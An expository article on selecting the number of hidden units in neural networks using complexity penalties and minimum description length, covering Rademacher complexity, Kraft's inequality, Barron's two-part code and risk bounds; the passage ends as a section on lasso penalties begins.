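# Choosing neural network size by penalised empirical risk and minimum description length

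## What it means to choose a network's size by a penalty

A neural network is a function assembled from layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples, but it does not determine the number of units or layers. Penalised empirical risk minimisation is a family of methods for choosing these numbers. These methods fit networks of several sizes, add a penalty for complexity to each network's training error, and keep the network with the smallest total. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle from data compression, leads to criteria of the same form, but the total is the length of a message from which a receiver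 could recover the training labels.

Training error alone is not enough to choose a network's size. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) counts (d+2)m+1 adjustable numbers in a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and m hidden units, so with 10 inputs a network of 5 units has 61 and a network of 50 units has 601. The larger network can copy the smaller one exactly by setting the output weights of 45 units to zero. Its lowest training error is therefore never higher, and on noisy data it is nearly always lower. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) note that for statistical models generally, when one model contains another, choosing by fit alone picks the larger, except on very special data.

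Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* illustrates the same problem with polynomials. Suppose the labels follow exp(x) plus noise, for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals exp(x), yet on a small sample the best parabola will probably predict new points about as well as it fits the old ones, while the best-fitting polynomial of unrestricted degree can fit the sample very closely but predict new points very badly. As the sample grows, higher degrees become safe to use, and the degree that MDL selects rises. The right size therefore depends on the number of examples as well as on the function that generates the labels.

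### Risk and the penalised criterion

Write the n training examples as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). The empirical risk of a predictor f is its average loss on them, and its risk is the expected loss on a new pair from the same source:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{loss}(y_i,f(x_i)),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{loss}(Y,f(X)).$$

Let $\mathcal F_m$ be the set of functions that a network with m hidden units can compute, $\hat f_m$ the one that training returns, and $f^*$ the best predictor under consideration at any size. The excess risk of $\hat f_m$ then splits in two:

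$$R(\hat f_m)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(\hat f_m)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_m}R(f)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_m}R(f)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Adding units shrinks the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error, because a richer class offers more ways to fit accidents of the sample. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out a lopsidedness here. The theory controls estimation error, while the judgement that a class holds good functions at all is informal and rests on what one knows about the problem. Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation goes some way to repairing this. It arranges classes in order of capacity and picks the class and function with the smallest sum of empirical risk and a capacity term, so the data help to strike the balance. In general form the criterion is

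$$\hat f=\arg\min_{m,\;f\in\mathcal F_m}\Big\{\hat R(f)+\mathrm{pen}_n(f)\Big\}.$$

The penalty may depend only on m, or it may depend on the weights. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, argue that counts of units and parameters only partly describe a learned predictor's complexity, because bounds on the size of the weights can control a class of networks whatever its width. A penalty on weights can also fix the number of units indirectly. In *Structured sparsification of hyperelastic physics-augmented neural networks* (2026), penalised training of networks that model elastic materials cut a network of 256 neurons to the same size as one that started with 16. The starting width still mattered only at the smallest penalty parameter, 10⁻⁶, where one model kept about 9 neurons when it started with 16, but 23 to 25 when it started with 64 or 256. A user who relies on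 such a penalty instead of choosing a width still has to choose the penalty parameter and justify that choice.

The usual alternative to a penalty is hold-out validation, which trains every candidate network on some of the examples and keeps the one that does best on the rest. Statisticians have long doubted that penalties can perform as well. In his *Rejoinder* (2007) to a discussion of his work on complexity penalties, Vladimir Koltchinskii reports that Gilles Blanchard and Pascal Massart stressed serious practical difficulties with penalisation. He replied that he did not expect the constants in the penalties to stay "prohibitively large" forever.

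### Three measures of complexity

All three measures can be computed from the values that functions in a class $\mathcal F$ take on the n training inputs, so each function becomes a vector $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$. We define the distance between two functions as the root mean square difference between their values on these inputs.

The metric entropy of a function class measures how many functions are needed to represent it to a given accuracy. It is defined as $\log N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F)$, where $N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover the class, and logarithms are natural here and throughout. Some authors instead use the packing number, which is the size of the largest set of functions in the class whose pairwise distances all exceed ε. The choice hardly matters, because the packing number lies between $N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F)$ and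 $N(\varepsilon/2,\mathcal F)$. The lower bound holds because a largest packing is already a cover at radius ε, and the upper bound holds because no ball of radius ε/2 can contain two members of the packing.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gaussian complexity replaces them with independent standard normal numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$:

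$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i),\qquad G_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i f(x_i).$$

These formulas use a factor of 1/n, with no factor of 2 and no absolute value. Published definitions differ, so a bound carried from one paper to another can easily be wrong by a factor of n. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use a factor of 2/n and take absolute values, which doubles the result for any class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, do not divide by n. Mourtada (2023), in *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity*, does not either, so his Gaussian width is $nG_n$.

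A class containing a single function has Rademacher complexity zero, since the random signs average out. The class of the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity about 0.08 at n = 100, because one of them always matches the majority sign. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the inputs has complexity 1, the maximum for functions with values in [−1, 1]. This is the case for a network that can memorise arbitrary labels.

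For a finite class of N functions with values in [−1, 1], the metric entropy is at most log N and equals log N once ε is small enough. The other two complexities also depend on N only through its logarithm. To see why, write $Z_f=\sum_i s_i f(x_i)$. For any λ > 0,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E\max_f Z_f}\;\le\;\mathbb E\sum_{f}e^{\lambda Z_f}\;\le\;N e^{\lambda^2 n/2}.$$

Take logarithms, divide by λ, and choose $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. Dividing by n leaves Massart's lemma,

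$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}},$$

and the same argument works for $G_n$. With 10,000 examples, a class of 1,000 functions has Rademacher complexity at most 0.037; a class of a million functions, at most 0.053.

For infinite classes, metric entropy replaces log N. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) treats Massart's lemma as the baseline for chaining, which covers the class at finer and finer radii and adds up the contributions. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) uses a bound in the other direction, $G_n(\mathcal F)\ge 0.34\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F)/n}$, so a class with small Gaussian complexity cannot need a large cover. Bartlett and Mendelson cite a result that Gaussian complexity is at least a constant times Rademacher complexity and at most a constant times log n times Rademacher complexity.

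Why should a talent for matching coin flips have anything to do with error on new data? The difficulty is that training picks $\hat f$ after seeing the examples, so its empirical risk is too flattering, and a guarantee has to cover every function that training might have picked. Bartlett and Mendelson's proof replaces the risk by the average loss on n fresh examples. Old and fresh examples come from the same source, so exchanging the i-th old one for the i-th fresh one changes nothing on average. Toss a coin for each i to decide whether to exchange, and the gap between the two averages becomes a sum with random signs. For classifiers with outputs ±1, and a class that contains the opposite of each of its members, their theorem reads as follows in the normalisation above. With probability at least 1−δ, every f in the class satisfies

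$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is an average over possible training inputs. Take 500 classifiers together with their 500 opposites, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The error rate on new data then exceeds the training error rate by at most 0.037 + 0.012, about five percentage points, whichever classifier training returns. For networks with real-valued outputs, *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) uses a bound of the same shape, in which the Rademacher term carries a factor of twice the steepness of the loss.

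A bound like this gives a penalty directly. We compute its right-hand side for each network size and keep the size with the smallest value. Bartlett and Mendelson call this procedure complexity regularisation.

### Messages and code lengths

Minimum description length (MDL) also leads to a sum of fit and complexity, but from a different starting point. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed that the best explanation of a data set is the one that allows the shortest description of it.

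A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message. Senders who want to run messages together without separators need a prefix code, in which no codeword begins another: 0, 10 and 11 for three messages a, b and c will do. Short codewords are a scarce resource. Kraft's inequality states the budget exactly: lengths $\ell(z)$ in bits belong to some prefix code if and only if $\sum_z 2^{-\ell(z)}\le 1$. The code just given spends 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 and has nothing left for a fourth message. Measured in nats, units of log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the bit, the condition becomes

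$$\sum_z e^{-\ell(z)}\le 1.$$

Kraft's inequality makes code lengths and probabilities interchangeable. Given a code with lengths $\ell(z)$ in nats, the numbers $e^{-\ell(z)}$ are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so they form a probability distribution, possibly with total mass below 1. Given a distribution q, the lengths −log₂ q(z), rounded up to whole bits, satisfy Kraft's inequality, so a code with those lengths exists. Rounding adds less than one bit to the entire message and is left out of the theory. For M equally likely messages, each length is log M. Pointing to one function in a class of N therefore takes log N nats, and pointing to one ball in a cover of radius ε takes exactly the metric entropy.

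Kraft's inequality also protects a code length from overfitting, provided the code is fixed before the data are seen. Afterwards, anyone can devise a code that sends the data as a single "1". Grünwald's tutorial shows that a code fixed beforehand shortens at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all binary strings of a given length by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million, so a large saving is evidence of a real regularity.

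In regression the message consists of the labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the usual protocol: Alice sends Bob the labels, and Bob already has the inputs. A network predicts labels from inputs and has no account of where the inputs came from. Sending them would cost the same whichever network Alice used, so it could not affect the choice. Now suppose each label is $f(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise with known standard deviation σ. Minus the log of the probability density of the labels is

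$$-\log p_f(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\frac n2\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Alice must round the labels because they are real numbers, and this adds another constant to the code length, which is larger for finer rounding. Neither constant depends on $f$, so with squared error as the loss, $n\hat R(f)/(2\sigma^2)$ is a code length in nats up to an additive constant.

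A two-part code sends a function first and then the labels with its help. Alice picks the function that minimises the total $\ell(f)-\log p_f(y\mid x)$, where $\ell$ is a code length over a countable list of candidates, so she has to round the weights of a network. Dividing the total by $n/(2\sigma^2)$ gives back the penalised criterion, with

$$\mathrm{pen}_n(f)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ell(f).$$

For 1,000 candidates with equal penalties, 10,000 examples and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.0014. The Massart bound for a class of that size was 0.037. The penalty is of order (log N)/n and the bound is of order √((log N)/n), although they apply to different loss functions. Kraft's inequality only forbids code lengths that are too short, so a penalty well above a valid code length still corresponds to a code, though a wasteful one. The number of hidden units takes few bits to send. A simple code in Grünwald's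 tutorial uses 2 log₂ m + 1 bits for a whole number m, about 12 bits for m = 50. Almost all of a large network's code length comes from its weights.

Two-part codes waste some of their budget, because Alice could send the same labels with the help of many different functions. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code avoids this by sending the labels in one part. It gives each possible set of labels u a probability proportional to the one it receives from the function that fits it best:

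$$p_{\mathrm{NML}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\max_f p_f(y\mid x)}{\sum_u\max_f p_f(u\mid x)}.$$

The logarithm of the denominator is the NML complexity, the excess code length over the best function in hindsight. This excess is the same for all data, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the best-fitting bias gives two heads probability 1, two tails probability 1, and each mixed result probability 1/4. These sum to 2.5 rather than 1, so the complexity is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats. With real-valued labels the sum becomes an integral, which can be infinite unless the class is restricted. For Gaussian noise and a bounded convex class, Mourtada gives an exact geometric formula for the complexity.

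NML complexity can separate models that a parameter count treats as equal. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated noisy valuations of 50 lotteries under two economic theories, expected utility and Yaari's dual theory. The value of a lottery is the sure amount that a person would find just as good. Each theory has two free parameters, but their NML complexities are 1.88 and 5.12 nats respectively. On data generated by expected utility, AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise the number of parameters, identified the right theory in 48% of simulations, cross-validation in 68%, and NML in 99%. One of the two theories was always true in these simulations, which may not be the case for real data. For regular models with k parameters, the code-length penalty is close to a parameter count. Grünwald and Roos give it as (k/2) log n plus a constant, where n is the number of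 observations. Their list of regular models consists essentially of exponential families and linear or generalised linear regression, and does not include neural networks.

Barron and Klusowski bring the two traditions together. They state that Rademacher and Gaussian complexity can serve as penalties, just as metric entropy can, and give the criterion a "rigorous total description-length interpretation". Any such claim about a penalty raises two questions. Does the penalty bound the risk, so that the network with the smallest total comes with a guarantee about new data? And is it a code length, so that

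$$\sum_f \exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\,\mathrm{pen}_n(f)}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\le 1$$

over all candidate networks of all sizes, and a receiver could decode the message?

A penalty may give a risk bound even if it does not correspond to a valid code. For example, if each of 1,000 candidates has a penalty of half of log 1,000 nats, the sum of exp(−penalty) is about 32. A code requires this sum to be at most 1, but a risk bound with a different constant may still hold. The penalty in a code can depend on the training inputs, which Bob also has, but not on the labels, because Bob could not compute it before decoding the message. A valid code does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Grünwald and Roos say that a total probability of at most 1 makes overfitting less likely, but that good results in practice need a further argument. For two-part codes, Andrew Barron supplied one by bounding the risk in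 terms of the code length, and he applied the bound to networks with one hidden layer.

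## Barron's code for networks with one hidden layer

Andrew Barron's criterion chooses the number m of hidden units in a network of the form

$$f_m(x)=c_0+\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_k\,\phi(a_k\cdot x+b_k).$$

The function φ is a sigmoid, meaning that it is bounded and approaches −1 at −∞ and +1 at +∞. Each unit has d input weights $a_k$, a threshold $b_k$ and an output weight $c_k$, so the network has m(d+2)+1 adjustable numbers, which we will call weights. By 1991 Barron had a general theory of penalised model selection, but no bound on how closely m units can approximate a given function. Barron (1994) added that bound in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* and combined it with the theory to get a formula for m. Barron assumes that the inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d and the labels in a known interval of length r.

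### A finite list of networks

A two-part code needs a countable list of candidates, so Barron restricts the weights to a grid. He first requires the absolute input weights of each unit to sum to at most τ, each threshold to be at most τ in absolute value, and the absolute output weights to sum to at most C. The grid has spacing ε/d for input weights, ε for thresholds, Cε/m for output weights and Cε for $c_0$.

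We can round any network within these limits to a neighbouring grid point. Let v ≥ 1 be a bound on both the height and the slope of φ. Rounding the d input weights moves the sum inside a unit by at most ε, and rounding the threshold moves it by at most another ε, so the unit's output changes by at most 2vε. The output weights sum to at most C, so these changes move the network's output by at most 2vCε. Rounding the output weights adds at most vCε, and rounding $c_0$ adds at most Cε. Since v ≥ 1, the network's output changes by at most 4vCε in total at every input in the cube.

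The grid is thus a finite cover of the whole class at radius 4vCε, and the logarithm of the number N of grid points is an upper bound on the metric entropy. Barron's count gives

$$\log N\le\big(m(d+2)+1\big)\,\log\frac{2e(1+\tau)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The same number is the length in nats of the first part of the two-part code, in which Alice tells Bob which grid point she has chosen.

The formula uses the same code length for every weight, and that length depends on how fine the grid is. Encoding a weight with spacing δ takes log(1/δ) nats plus a constant. Near the best-fitting value, rounding raises the sum of squared errors by an amount proportional to nδ², so the second part of the message grows by κnδ² nats for some constant κ. The total κnδ² + log(1/δ) is smallest at δ = 1/√(2κn), where the weight takes ½ log n nats plus a constant. A finer grid would record digits that n examples cannot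 determine. The argument relies on the squared error being flat at its minimum. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, note that when the likelihood has only first-order smoothness, the best spacing is of order 1/n and the code length per weight doubles to log n.

In a network the limit τ also has to grow with m, because Barron's approximation uses increasingly steep sigmoids to approximate step functions. For the ramp sigmoid, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, τ is 2√m. The best ε also grows in proportion to √m, so the growth cancels and the code length per weight stays at ½ log n plus a constant that does not depend on m.

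The complete criterion minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_m(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\Big(\log N_m+2\log(1+m)\Big)$$

over all m and all grid points, where $N_m$ is the size of the grid for m units. The term 2 log(1+m) encodes the number of units, and it satisfies Kraft's inequality because the sum of 1/(1+m)² over m ≥ 1 is about 0.64. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and λ = 2σ², this is exactly the two-part code length, up to scale and an additive constant. A user who does not know a suitable C can try C = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and add 2 log(1+C) for the choice, which is 4.8 nats for C = 10.

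Barron also allows code lengths that differ between networks of the same size. He takes a prior probability density over all weight vectors, divides the space into small boxes, and sets each box's code length to minus the log of its prior probability. This length is the sum of minus the log of the density and minus the log of the box's volume. Bayesian training that maximises posterior probability uses only the density term. For a network of fixed size the two procedures nearly agree, but the volume term lengthens the code with every extra weight, so Barron's method can also compare networks of different sizes.

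### From code length to risk

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, connected the length of a two-part code to the error of the predictor that it selects. Let p* be the true density of the labels given the inputs, and $p_f$ the density under a candidate f. Choose $\hat f$ to minimise $-\log p_f(y\mid x)+\alpha\,\ell(f)$, where ℓ satisfies Kraft's inequality and α > 1. In the form that *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (2024) gives for labels with inputs, the theorem is

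$$\mathbb E\,d_\alpha(p^*,p_{\hat f})\;\le\;\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\hat f}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\,\ell(\hat f)\Big],\qquad d_\alpha(p^*,p_f)=-\alpha\log\mathbb E\Big(\frac{p_f}{p^*}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The quantity $d_\alpha$ is a Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, here computed for a single new example. The right-hand side is the redundancy per example, the expected number of nats that Alice wastes compared with a sender who knows p*. Since $\hat f$ minimises the total, the redundancy is at most

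$$\min_f\Big\{D(p^*\Vert p_f)+\frac{\alpha\,\ell(f)}{n}\Big\},$$

where D is the relative entropy, the expected value of log(p*/p_f). Barron and Cover named this minimum the index of resolvability. It is the best available compromise between a candidate that is close to the truth and one that is short to describe.

The proof is brief in the version that Barron and colleagues take from Jonathan Li's thesis. For each candidate f, take the likelihood ratio $p_f/p^*$ on the whole sample, raise it to the power 1/α, and divide by its own expected value $A_f$. Call the result $r_f$; its expectation is 1. The sum

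$$W=\sum_f e^{-\ell(f)}\,r_f$$

then has expectation at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. All its terms are non-negative, so W is at least as large as the term for $\hat f$, even though $\hat f$ depends on the data. Taking logarithms, multiplying by α, and using $-\alpha\log A_{\hat f}=n\,d_\alpha(p^*,p_{\hat f})$ gives

$$n\,d_\alpha(p^*,p_{\hat f})\le\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\hat f}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\,\ell(\hat f)+\alpha\log W.$$

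By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of log W is at most log 1 = 0, which gives the theorem. Barron and colleagues use α = 2, and they also show that for this value the bound rarely fails by much on a single data set. The probability that the divergence exceeds the redundancy per example by more than t is at most exp(−nt/2), which is less than 1% for 10,000 examples and t = 0.001.

The proof uses Kraft's inequality at only one point, so a penalty that violates it can still give a risk bound. Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, show that when the sum of exp(−penalty/2) is a finite number z greater than 1, the bound for α = 2 rises by 2 log z/n. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with half the necessary code length, z is 178 and the extra term is about 10.4/n. They also state that if a cover contains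 a candidate within relative entropy ε² of the truth, the best-fitting member of the cover has risk at most ε² plus 2/n times the metric entropy.

### Why the code length needs a multiplier above 1

An ordinary two-part code has α = 1, and the theorem then gives no information. The expected value of $p_f/p^*$ is at most 1 for every density, and it equals 1 whenever p* is positive wherever $p_f$ is. When it equals 1, the divergence $d_1$ is zero, even if $p_f$ is a poor approximation to p*.

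Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives an example in which the failure occurs, so it is not due to a weakness of the proof. The data are n observations drawn from 2M equally likely outcomes, with M much larger than n. The list of candidates contains the true distribution, with prior probability 1/4, and 2ⁿ false ones that share the remaining 3/4 equally. Each false distribution is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the outcomes. Any one of these halves contains all n observations with probability close to 2⁻ⁿ, but there are 2ⁿ of them, so there is a good chance that at least one does.

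Such a distribution gives each observation probability 1/M instead of 1/(2M), which shortens the second part of the message by n log 2 nats. Its own description is n log 2 − log 3 nats longer than that of the true distribution. Plain MDL therefore prefers it by log 3 ≈ 1.1 nats at any sample size, although it assigns probability zero to half of the possible outcomes. The index of resolvability is at most (log 4)/n, which tends to zero as n grows. With α = 2, the total for the false distribution is n log 2 − 2 log 3 nats longer than that for the true one, so MDL selects the true distribution from n = 4 onwards.

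*Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* compares plain MDL with a Bayesian average over all candidates when predicting one observation at a time. If the true source has a code length of ℓ nats, the bound on total error is proportional to ℓ for the average and to exp(ℓ) for MDL. For ℓ = 7, these factors are 7 and about 1,100. In general, the MDL bound cannot be improved.

These examples use long lists of equally probable candidates. Zhang also proves that plain MDL converges at the rate set by the index of resolvability when the prior probabilities decay fast enough along a list that does not change with n. This result does not cover a grid of network weights, because the grid points have equal probability and their number grows with n.

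How large should α be? For Gaussian noise we can work this out. Write $\mathrm{MSE}(f)$ for the average of $(f(x_i)-f^*(x_i))^2$ over the training inputs, where f* is the true regression function. Then $D=\mathrm{MSE}/(2\sigma^2)$ and $d_\alpha=(1-1/\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSE}/(2\sigma^2)$, so the theorem becomes

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat f)\le\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\min_f\Big\{\mathrm{MSE}(f)+\frac{2\sigma^2\alpha\,\ell(f)}{n}\Big\}.$$

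The code length is multiplied by α²/(α−1), which has its minimum value of 4 at α = 2. At α = 1.1 this factor is 12.1, and the factor on the approximation error is 11. A value of α near 2 is therefore a sensible default. The product αℓ is also a valid code length, though longer than necessary, so a criterion with α = 2 still corresponds to a message that Bob can decode.

Barron's theorem for networks assumes that the labels lie in an interval of length r, rather than that the noise is Gaussian, and it requires λ > 5r²/3. The risk is then at most a constant times the index of resolvability, and the constant is 7 for λ = 2r² and 2.5 for λ = 3r². Labels in such an interval have variance at most r²/4, so the Gaussian code's value λ = 2σ² is at most r²/2. The proof thus needs a penalty at least 3.3 times the Gaussian code length. Barron writes that λ = 2σ² may also work without Gaussian noise,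 but that nobody had proved it.

### How many units

The index of resolvability needs a figure for the approximation error, and Barron obtains one from the Fourier transform of the target. Write the target as a superposition of waves,

$$f^*(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,F(\omega)\,d\omega,\qquad C=\int\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d|\omega_j|\Big)\,|F(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

The constant C adds up the strengths of a function's waves, each weighted by its frequency, so it is large for functions that oscillate quickly or strongly. For the single wave cos(ω·x), C is the sum of the |ω_j|. The function cos x₁ + … + cos x₁₀ has C = 10, and the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) in ten dimensions has C ≈ 8. Barron shows that some network with m units, whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most C, has mean squared error of order C²/m. The exponent of m in this bound does not depend on the input dimension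 d. Barron proves the bound by sampling units at random.

The penalty for a network with about md weights is of order (md/n) log n. Adding the two gives Barron's bound on the risk,

$$\text{excess risk}=O\Big(\frac{C^2}{m}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{md}{n}\log n\Big).$$

If we set the constants to 1, the derivative with respect to m is −C²/m² + (d log n)/n. It vanishes at

$$m\approx C\Big(\frac{n}{d\log n}\Big)^{1/2},$$

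where the two terms are equal and the total is 2C(d log n/n)^½. Barron proves that the same rate holds when the criterion chooses m from the data, without knowledge of C.

With n = 10,000 examples, d = 10 inputs and C = 10, the formula gives about 104 units, and the network has 1,249 weights. At ½ log 10,000 ≈ 4.6 nats each, encoding the weights takes about 5,750 nats, or 0.58 nats per label. Encoding m takes another 9.3 nats. Another unit adds 12 weights, or 55 nats, so under the plain code it is worth including only if it lowers the sum of squared errors by more than 110σ². With 40,000 examples the formula gives 194 units.

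The constants matter at these sample sizes. For the ramp sigmoid with σ = 1 and λ = 2, Barron's count of the grid points gives about 9.8 nats per weight, roughly twice ½ log n, which raises the total code length for the weights to about 12,300 nats. Doubling the code length per weight divides the optimal m by √2, so it falls from 104 to 74.

The formula also describes the worst function with a given C. The sum of ten cosines, for example, has a variance of only about 0.19 when the inputs are spread evenly over the cube. With σ = 1, even a perfect fit would shorten the second part of the message by only about 960 nats compared with a constant prediction. At 55 nats per unit, a network with more than about 17 units would make the whole message longer than a constant prediction would. The criterion would therefore select far fewer than 104 units, and this ability is the main reason to choose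 m from the data.

Barron contrasts this rate with the classical theory of smooth functions, in which the best possible squared error for functions with s bounded derivatives falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 1 and d = 10 the exponent is −1/6, compared with −1/2 for networks, apart from the logarithm. He also shows that no fixed set of m basis functions, such as polynomials or sinusoids chosen in advance, can achieve a squared error below order (1/m)^(2/d) for every function with a given C. Networks avoid this limit because training adjusts the units themselves. However, C can also depend on d. It grows only in proportion to d for some families, including the bell-shaped function above, but Barron points out that it grows exponentially with d for many radial functions and many products of one-variable functions. The optimal m and the risk bound then grow exponentially too.

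The approach extends beyond these networks. *Risk bounds for model selection via penalization* (Barron, Birgé and Massart, 1999) treats general lists of models, including polynomials, wavelets and neural nets, with a penalty roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by n. The selected model achieves the best trade-off on the list between approximation error and number of parameters, up to constants. If the list must serve many kinds of smoothness at once, it may contain so many models that the risk bound is worse by a slowly growing factor.

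### Continuous weights and step units

Barron's grid works only if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the network's output at every input. A unit that jumps from −1 to 1 violates this condition, because moving its threshold even slightly changes its output by 2 at some input. No finite grid then covers the class when distance is measured by the largest difference in output over all inputs.

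Krzyżak and Linder (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, solve the problem by measuring distance only at the training inputs. Their networks use radial units, whose output depends on the distance of the input from a centre, but they note that similar results hold for sigmoids. The units may have jumps as long as their total variation is finite. The weights are continuous, and the only restriction is a bound on the sum of the absolute output weights. With squared loss they obtain the same rate as Barron.

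Measuring distance at the training inputs works for a step unit because the unit only divides the inputs into two groups with a hyperplane. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n inputs, but hyperplanes in d dimensions achieve at most (en/(d+1))^(d+1) of them. For n = 10,000 and d = 10, the logarithm of the number of divisions is at most 86 nats for hyperplanes, compared with 6,931 for all possible divisions.

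Cheang and Barron (2001), in *Penalized least squares, model selection, convex hull classes and neural nets*, turn such counts into an explicit penalty for networks of step units. Let $\bar B$ be twice the sum of the bounds on the labels and on the network's outputs. The penalty must be at least

$$\frac{\bar B^2}{n}\Big[(d+1)\,m\log\frac{2en}{d+1}+m\log\frac{en^2}{2}+\log(m+1)+4+\log\frac1{q(m)}\Big],$$

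where the numbers q(m) sum to 1 over all m, for example q(m) = 6/(π²m²). The 2n inside the first logarithm comes from a proof that compares the training examples with n fresh ones. The direction and threshold of a unit cost about log n nats per weight, where smooth sigmoids cost ½ log n. The reason is the lack of second-order smoothness: moving a step by δ changes the squared error by an amount proportional to δ instead of δ².

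The excess risk is at most four times the best sum of approximation error and penalty, plus $4\bar B^2/n$. Cheang and Barron compare this penalty with two others. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation uses a penalty of the order of the square root of (md log n)/n. Balancing it against C²/m gives a slower rate for the risk, n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithms. Akaike's criterion uses a smaller penalty, without the log n, but Cheang and Barron state that the risk bound then fails in general for models such as networks, whose parameters enter nonlinearly.

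The logarithm is not always necessary, however. Zhang shows that when the true density belongs to a smooth family with a fixed number of parameters, the two-part estimator has risk of order 1/n, although the index of resolvability is of order (log n)/n. His sharper bound depends only on the number of candidates close to the truth. In such a family, the ½ log n per weight is needed to make the message decodable but not to achieve low risk.

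The constants in Cheang and Barron's penalty are too large for practical use at moderate sample sizes. Suppose the labels and outputs lie in [−1, 1], so that $\bar B^2=16$. With n = 10,000 and d = 10, each additional unit adds at least 112 to the bracket and 0.18 to the penalty. The average squared label is at most 1, so adding units to a one-unit network can reduce the empirical risk by at most 1. The criterion therefore never selects more than six units.

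Without the grid, the criterion is also no longer exactly the length of a message. Kraft's inequality is a sum over a countable list, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuum of weights. Alice can still send a message by rounding her network to a member of a finite cover, and Cheang and Barron's penalty is large enough to account for the bits that identify that member. But the criterion is computed from the unrounded network, which fits the labels slightly differently.

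### The search for the minimum and the price of weights

With Barron's grid, the penalty both bounds the risk and is the length of a code that Bob can decode. But the risk bound applies only to the global minimum of the criterion. In the example with 104 units at 4.6 nats per weight, the grid has about exp(5,750) points, too many to search exhaustively. Barron reports that McCaffrey and Gallant extended his theorem to least squares over continuous weights. Their version needs no grid but still requires the global minimum.

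Cheang and Barron relax this requirement. Their theorem covers any training method that brings the empirical risk to no more than 4c²/m above its minimum over the convex class, where c bounds the sum of the absolute output weights. Lee Jones's relaxed greedy algorithm, which adds one unit at a time, meets this condition. Each step still needs a good solution to a smaller global problem, finding the best new unit among all directions and thresholds. For gradient descent on all the weights at once, the theorem gives a guarantee only if one can show that the result is this close to the minimum.

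The other drawback is that the penalty per weight rules out large networks. Barron limits the search to m ≤ n/d, or 1,000 units in the example, and remarks that the best m is typically much smaller, so the criterion cannot select a network with many more weights than examples. The penalty also does not depend on the size of the weights. On a uniform grid, a unit with an output weight of 0.01 adds the same 55 nats as a unit with an output weight of 5, although deleting the first would hardly change any prediction.

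## Turning a penalty on the sum of weights into a code length

A penalty of the form λΣ|w| adds an amount proportional to the size of each weight, so a weight of 5 adds 500 times as much as a weight of 0.01. It also pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a unit whose output weight is zero drops out of the network. Statisticians call least squares with this penalty the lasso. As with Cheang and Barron's penalty, the weights vary continuously, so the criterion is not directly the length of a message.

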